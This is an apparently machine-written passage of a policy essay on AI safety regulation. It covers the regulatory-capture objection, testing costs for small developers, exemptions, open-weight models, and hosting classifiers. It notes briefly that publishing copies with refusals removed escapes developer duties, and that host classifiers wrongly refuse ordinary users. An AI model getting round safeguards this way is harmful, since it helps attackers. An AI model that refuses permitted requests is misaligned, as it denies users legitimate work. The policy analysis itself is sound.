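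Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. If competitors have to charge more or leave the market, prices rise, and the company gains if its price rises more than its cost per unit does. A leading developer that already tests its models would pay almost nothing extra under a testing law, so even a small price rise would make the law profitable for it.

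David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, applied the argument to Anthropic in October 2025. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. OpenAI had faced the same charge since May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable models.

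An example shows why small companies worry. Suppose a law requires serious testing that costs every developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. The last column shows an alternative in which the companies split the $150 million total in proportion to their revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost of its own tests | Share of revenue | Cost if all pay the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $50 million | 0.1% | $148 million |
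| $500 million | $50 million | 10% | $1.85 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | 100% | $0.19 million |

The largest company would spend a negligible share of its revenue on its own tests. The smallest would have to spend everything it earns, so it would close, sell itself to a competitor or stop building capable models. The same rules that removed one follower's advantage in the earlier example would drive a smaller follower out of the market.

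### Whether the labs' lobbying fits the objection

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

This support does not fit well with a strategy of raising rivals' costs, because the law puts its expensive duties on OpenAI and Anthropic and spares the start-ups that Sacks was worried about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this reply in 2025, saying that his company had backed California's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

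The labs' opposition to an earlier bill suggests a different kind of capture. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only large, expensive models even though smaller ones might be as dangerous.

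The leading labs mostly fought a bill that could have cost them a lot, and some later supported laws that cost them little, as one would expect from companies that want light rules for themselves. This also fits Stigler's theory, since an industry can benefit from weakening regulation as well as from using it against newcomers. Companies may also prefer similar laws in several states to fifty different ones. This doesn't make the later laws harmful to start-ups, but it is a reason to doubt that they are strict enough.

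A rule can be good even if some people support it for selfish reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans shut down their competitors that day. The bootleggers' support is a reason to read the law carefully, but it doesn't show whether Sunday drinking is harmful.

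### How to lighten the burden on small developers

The simplest reply to the capture objection is to exempt small companies, as the American states do. Governments could also do the testing themselves. AISI and CAISI already test some followers' open-weight models, so a small developer could hand over its model before release instead of building its own testing team. The developer would still have to pay to fix any problems the tests found.

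A third answer is to pool the cost and charge companies according to their size. In the table, this cuts the smallest company's bill from $50 million to about $190,000 and almost triples the largest company's. It would also be a fair test of the leaders' motives, since a lab that wants safe competitors should be willing to pay part of their testing costs, while one that wants fewer competitors would prefer each company to pay for itself.

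The worry about small companies also depends on the law applying to all their models. Most start-ups build products that no criminal needs, and the law could exempt them after a short screening test. AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, for example, take far less effort than a full assessment. Only models that scored well on the screening test would need the expensive tests.

### The exemption dilemma

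Exempting small companies answers the capture objection but lets some free-riders avoid the rules. Revenue indicates what a company can afford to pay, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the company's model could do, because an attacker can misuse a model regardless of how much its developer earns.

An exempt start-up could be the careless follower in the earlier example, where sending a fifth of dangerous requests to a model with weak safeguards raised the number answered from 10 to 188 in every 1,000. The start-up might have only 1% of the industry's revenue, or almost none if it publishes its weights.

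Removing the exemption brings back the capture problem. A start-up with $50 million in revenue can't meet a requirement that costs $50 million, and if it closes, the leaders get its customers. Lowering the threshold from $500 million to $100 million would only move the dilemma to a different group of companies.

The best solution is probably to divide the duties. Published frameworks, yearly audits and regular reports to officials cost every company about the same and do little to protect the public from a small one, so it makes sense to require them only above a revenue threshold. The duty not to release a dangerous ability without protection should depend on what the model can do. Publicly funded testers would find that out, and the developer could respond by adding classifiers, keeping the weights private or leaving the ability out.

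Pesticide law works a little like this. Congress lets a small manufacturer share the cost of safety tests, but its size doesn't exempt it from the testing requirement.

Some start-ups would still lose under this arrangement. A start-up that built a model with strong hacking skills but couldn't afford to protect it would have to hold it back, while a leader with a similar model could sell it. Critics would be right that this gives the leader an advantage. But it is easier to justify than general compliance costs, because it affects only models that have failed a test, and the leader's models have to pass the same test.

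### Developers abroad and downloadable weights

On paper, both the AI Act and the state laws cover a developer in Hangzhou. The Act requires foreign companies to appoint an EU representative for the Commission to deal with, unless their model qualifies for the open-source exemption. A Chinese company with European customers risks losing business if it ignores the Commission. One that only publishes weights has much less to lose, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from it.

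A withdrawal order would also have less effect on open weights. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, nobody in Europe could use it by the next day. An order to withdraw open weights would stop only new downloads from the developer.

The rules also mostly don't apply to people who modify another company's published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations for a model like V4-Pro. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes a copy of the model with its refusals removed has none of the duties of the company that trained it.

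Control over hosting could reach further. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte per parameter it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 44 of the best consumer graphics cards hold. Nearly everyone who uses it therefore relies on somebody else's computers. A company that hosts the model and sells access to it can screen every request with a text classifier such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard, and can check who its customers are. That would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes a model's weights.

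Current law places few duties on companies that host AI models. Illinois puts its duties on whoever trained the model, so a company that only sells access to Kimi K3 has no duties under that law. A rule for hosts could forbid them to sell access to a model with dangerous abilities unless they run adequate classifiers.

Suppose 700 of every 1,000 dangerous requests to an open-weight model go through such hosts, and the hosts' classifiers block 90% of them. Hosted copies then answer 70 requests and private copies answer the other 300, for a total of 370 instead of 1,000. If the rule drives people away until only 300 requests go through hosts, the total rises to 730. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to switch, since users can choose a host in a country without the rule or run the model on rented computers. The cloud company renting out those computers usually can't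 read the requests, but it could ask customers who rent enough machines to run a very large model to identify themselves.

This protection is temporary. Epoch estimates that models that fit on a single consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year, and people can run those without a host. Control over hosting would therefore give defenders some extra months for each new ability. It would also subject ordinary customers to wrong refusals from models that many of them chose for the lack of restrictions.

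Governments could also refuse to buy untested models and require banks, hospitals and power companies to use only tested ones. A follower that wants those customers would then have a reason to test its models. These rules would protect the customers from faulty or easily hijacked models, but they wouldn't stop criminals from using untested models, because criminals don't buy through official channels.

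Only China's government can force a Chinese developer to make changes before a model's weights are public, as its proposed export ban on hacking tools seems to have done at Tencent and Moonshot. But Beijing acted for its own reasons, and the proposal doesn't cover help with biological weapons.
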